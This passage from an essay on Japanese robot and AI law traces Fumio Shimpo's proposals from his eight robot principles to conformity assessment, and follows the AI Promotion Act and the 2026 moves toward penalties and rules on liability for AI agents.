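That is an impressive record, but it is a single success, and Shimpo chose it with the outcome already known. Countries that wanted to exchange data had a commercial reason to adopt similar rules, and by Shimpo's account they also had to respond to binding European law. It is hard to say how far the principles would have spread without these pressures. Trade in robots might similarly help robot principles spread, although countries can trade robot vacuum cleaners without agreeing on much.

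### The objection from industry

People working in robotics objected almost at once. Shimpo reports their fear that tighter regulation would chill development, and cites an article of 18 January 2016 in the *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun*, an industrial newspaper. Its headline refers to objections from the industry and possible difficulty in starting the new law society. The society still did not exist in July 2018, although an association of information lawyers had set up a robot law study group, led by Shimpo, in May 2016. Shimpo does not say whether the objections caused the delay.

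The same disagreement arose outside Japan. When RoboLaw's guidelines came out, Robohub's *Hot topic* (2014) reported that several legal and policy experts wanted early regulation with frequent revision, while some researchers worried that early regulation would hold robotics back before the field had properly begun.

Shimpo replied in part that his critics had misunderstood him, since he was not asking for a "Robot Law". In the 2018 slides he also rejected the idea of starting from absolute safety, which no developer could promise, and criticised the failure to do more about chilling effects.

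Shimpo's better reply is that Japanese research and development was already suffering from a chilling effect, although no regulation of it existed. He linked this to Japan's legal culture and its attitude to compliance. If cautious companies hold back because they cannot tell what the law will require, leaving the law unclear does not protect them, and a sensible rule might even encourage them.

The reply is reasonable, but it is a better argument for clear rules than for his eight principles. A manufacturer that wants to know whether it must pay for the visitor's wrist injury learns very little from the word "responsibility". It may even worry more, since it now knows that someone will be held responsible but not who. The critics also understood the direction of the plan better than Shimpo acknowledged. He did expect principles to lead to binding rules, and by 2020 he was proposing to write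 basic principles into a statute. But the critics had not shown that such rules would slow development.

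## How has the chapter been cited, and what did Shimpo argue later?

The easiest citation of the chapter to confirm is Shimpo's own, in a footnote to his 2020 article on whether AI principles work. For details of the eight principles, the footnote refers readers to his 2017 overview of robot law, the chapter, and *Robot Rules*, a 2019 book on regulating AI by the lawyer Jacob Turner. Shimpo therefore cites the chapter as a source for his principles, not for Japanese policy or to support soft law. The article argues that non-binding principles are no longer enough.

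Citations by other scholars are harder to trace. Judging by the footnote, Turner also describes the eight principles, but may not have taken them from the chapter. The handbook came out three days before 2019 began, so a 2019 book could as easily have drawn on the journal article of May 2018. A citation count would not establish the chapter's influence either. In the footnote, Shimpo gives the chapter the longer title that Keio lists for the journal article, so a search by title will probably mix the two works. The page numbers are the safest way to identify the chapter.

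### A boom in principles

Shimpo wrote the 2020 article that January for a journal that the communications ministry publishes. He predicted an "AI principles boom". About ten Japanese companies had published AI principles by then, and he expected many more to follow, some only to avoid being left out.

The article grew out of a December 2019 talk, for which Shimpo had collected 97 sets of principles and guidelines from Japan and abroad. By his account, work on them picked up in 2016, public bodies began producing them much faster in 2018, and companies joined in earnest in 2019. The count is rough, because his list includes a South Korean master plan for an "intelligent information society" and a well-known report on malicious uses of AI, neither of which is mainly a set of principles. The list also wrongly classes the American Medical Association as a government body.

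Shimpo expected researchers to produce tables showing which principles appear in which documents, and he accepted that a young field needs such surveys. But he thought that publishing a principle achieves nothing by itself, and that a principle matters only if people need it and act on it.

### Copied promises

Shimpo had seen what could go wrong from Japan's experience with privacy policies. In 2004, the cabinet adopted a policy that encouraged companies to publish privacy policies, although the data protection law did not require them. Many companies copied another company's, and some copies still contained the original company's name. Those had disappeared by 2020, but many policies were still identical.

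Shimpo blamed the lack of consequences. A company broke no law if it had no privacy policy, or if its policy misdescribed what it did with people's data but it had properly disclosed its purposes and the other matters on the statutory list. An expert panel had complained in 2011 that privacy policies had become largely an empty formality, and had suggested looking at American law for a remedy.

That remedy is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company breaks a promise to protect personal data, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat that as deception and, after a hearing, order the company to stop. A company that disobeys the order faces a civil penalty. Shimpo gives this as up to $10,000 per violation for each day the violation continues, which is the figure in the statute before adjustment for inflation. Banks,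 airlines and telecommunications carriers are exempt because other agencies regulate them.

Shimpo similarly suggested that the law could require businesses to disclose their AI principles, as Japanese law already requires disclosures for some consumer sales and financial products. The authorities could then act if a company's conduct differed from its published principles. In May 2019, he had proposed the same idea for privacy policies to Japan's data protection commission.

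The proposal would work better for some promises than for others. A regulator can check whether a company tested its system before release as promised, but would find it much harder to prove that the company failed to respect human dignity. As long as publishing principles is voluntary, enforcement also gives a careful company a reason to promise less. Compulsory disclosure would remove that option, but somebody would still have to decide what a company must disclose, and the proposal would then start to resemble ordinary regulation.

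### A basic act for emerging technology

Shimpo wanted to put basic principles into a statute, which he called the Basic Act on Promoting the Use of Emerging Technology. In Japan, a basic act sets the goals and responsibilities for a field of policy and usually leaves detailed rules to other laws. He hoped that a law to promote new technology would not be misunderstood as his eight principles had been in 2015. Companies might welcome it, because they could advertise that their products followed the principles.

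The sketch Shimpo showed in December 2019 was modest, with no regulator and no penalties. Its goals include letting everyone benefit from new technology, making industry more competitive and reducing unequal access. Safety is one of nine policy headings, which also include research, education, use by government and international cooperation. Shimpo had adapted the sketch from an existing basic act on information networks. He acknowledged this by writing "copy" in brackets on the slide, presumably as a joke, since the talk was about copied principles.

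Shimpo's precedent was again the OECD privacy principles, and the OECD's 2013 revision of its guidelines fits his idea of successive stages. By then its members had privacy laws, so the OECD no longer needed to ask for legislation and instead asked for leadership at the highest level of government, the involvement of everyone concerned, and wide adoption in the public and private sectors. Shimpo thought the OECD's AI principles of May 2019 could have a similar influence, and that Japan should already be planning how to make any resulting law effective.

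He was also worried about Europe, where officials were preparing a white paper on AI regulation, with options ranging from voluntary measures to binding requirements for high-risk uses. Shimpo expected the EU to set the rules for other countries again, as it had with data protection. His evidence was thin because, as he acknowledged, he relied on a news site's account of a leaked draft. But he was right about the direction. The EU later adopted an AI Act with large fines, and by November 2026 Japanese officials were using it as a comparison when drafting their own penalties.

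### The 2025 chapter

In the handbook's 2025 edition, Shimpo goes much further than a basic act and proposes new regulation for the research, development, use, sale and supply of AI in Japan. According to the abstract, Shimpo stresses the shortcomings of "every self-regulatory approach", because such approaches rely on voluntary initiatives for compliance rather than hard law.

His alternative starts with technical standards that would act as "de facto mandatory standards", which normally means standards that the law doesn't require but that a company can't do business without. Companies would also follow management system standards, which cover how an organisation plans, carries out, checks and corrects its work. A "Japanese AI System Conformity Assessment Scheme" would be used to test compliance. Conformity assessment is common for electrical goods and medical devices, where the manufacturer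 or an independent body checks a product against published requirements. An AI Supervisory Authority would decide how to regulate AI in accordance with the scheme, and legislation would give the arrangement a legal basis.

This addresses copying better than enforceable promises would. A company can easily copy another company's principles, but doing so will not help its robot pass a test. The management standards are the weaker part of the plan. Japan has long had one for personal information, JIS Q 15001, and in 2020 Shimpo named the policies that companies publish under it as typical examples of copying. The plan's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on who does the assessments and what happens to companies that fail.

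Another difficulty is that software updates may change a product containing AI after it is sold, a European concern that Shimpo noted in 2020. A test before sale is weak evidence about the version a customer is running two years later. Regular checks under a management standard could help, if the assessors look at more than the paperwork.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's government favored voluntary action for longer than Shimpo did. In March 2019 it adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Cabinet Office bases on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The drafters chose to treat AI as "highly complex information systems in general" rather than as any particular technology, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Such a broad definition does no harm in a statement of values, but under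 a law with penalties, a company would need to know whether it was covered.

The Japanese government's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) still favoured a combination of existing laws and guidelines when it was preparing for legislation in early 2025. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it came into force on 4 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, and the rest took effect by September.

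The Act is short, with 28 articles and some supplementary provisions. The English text is in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Four provisions matter most here:

- **Article 7** covers businesses that develop, provide or use AI. They are to endeavour to use it actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Research institutes and citizens need only endeavour to cooperate.
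- **Article 13** requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms.
- **Article 16** requires the government to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice.
- **Supplementary Article 2** requires the government to review the Act and take any measures it finds necessary.

The Act contains no penalties. It imposes a legal duty to cooperate but gives the government no means of enforcing it, so in practice the duty works much like soft law. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* contrasts the Act's focus on basic policies with the detailed prohibitions in the EU's AI Act.

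The Act looks a lot like Shimpo's 2019 sketch. Both combine general principles with research, education, government use of the technology and international cooperation. The drafters may not have used his proposal, since Japanese basic acts tend to resemble each other. They left out the part he had argued for most carefully, a way to hold companies to their published principles. Article 3 contains "basic principles", but these mainly direct government policy. Article 13 comes closest to the path he had traced for the OECD privacy principles because it brings international norms into a statute, but the result is another set of guidelines.

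The government published those guidelines on 19 December 2025 and adopted its first AI Basic Plan four days later. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes the plan as "not a regulatory code". The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) followed in July 2026. The government still wanted Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and encouraged businesses to act voluntarily. But it now worried about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It mentioned autonomous cyberattacks and uncertainty about who is responsible for what an agent does, and promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

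### Towards penalties

The review moved quickly after a Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October 2026. Two weeks later, officials proposed safety duties for companies with highly capable AI, along with government orders backed by penalties, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞. The working group had a fuller outline by 18 November.

One reason for the change was that voluntary cooperation had failed. According to the outline, which 日本時事新聞 quotes at length, some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries. Companies had a statutory duty to cooperate, but some could apparently ignore it without consequences. This is still better evidence for Shimpo's criticism of self-regulation than anything he had in 2020, when he had to argue from privacy policies.

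In the outline, the working group was still cautious about regulation. It thought it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep dealing with most risks. New duties would apply only where AI might cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, through terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or through unexpected behaviour. The table compares the outline with the Act and with Shimpo's 2025 proposal.

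| | Shimpo's 2025 chapter | AI Promotion Act | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development, use, sale and supply of AI | Research, development and use of AI | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign companies |
| Main duty on companies | Meet standards that are mandatory in practice | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures and report serious harm |
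| Oversight | A new AI Supervisory Authority | A strategic headquarters of all cabinet ministers, under the prime minister | The government, with a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Enforcement | Hard law and conformity assessment | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, orders and penalties |

The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company could be punished for failing to report or comply once the government stepped in, but not simply for neglecting a safety measure. This resembles the FTC procedure that Shimpo described, in which a company is usually fined after it disobeys an order. But the FTC can start from the company's own promises, whereas Japan would start from a statutory duty. The outline gives no maximum penalty and no capability threshold, so it is hard to judge how strict the system would be.

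At a hearing on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced models. One might not have expected this from industry, given the objections to Shimpo's principles a decade earlier. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. The conformity assessment Shimpo proposes could well be such a duty, and none of the outline's five headings provides for it.

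On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. The government wanted to submit it to parliament but had not finalised the text.

Meanwhile, Japan has continued to deregulate. Another government council is discussing which rules hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who oversees both efforts, presented Japan's early AI principles to the G7 in 2016 as communications minister.

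### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

The proposed penalties would do little for an individual who suffers a loss. For such cases, the government has so far produced only METI's guidance on existing law. On 24 November, a separate panel of 12 experts, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, began work on liability and compensation. The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

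Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) gives two examples of the problem. An AI agent might buy something its user did not want, or fail to cancel a hotel booking. Under current law, it is unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, said he wanted a framework without "a vacuum of responsibility". 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel would also consider how much of the work legally reserved for licensed professionals AI may do. The panel planned to settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

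Shimpo's 2018 idea of applying the rules for minors to contracts made by an AI works fairly well for an agent that exceeds its budget. The user might be able to cancel the purchase, much as a parent can cancel a child's. But the seller would then bear the loss, even though the user chose the agent and gave it access to a payment card. Under a rule based on agency law, the person who delegates a task is generally responsible for it, so the user would usually bear the loss instead. Neither rule determines when the developer should pay.
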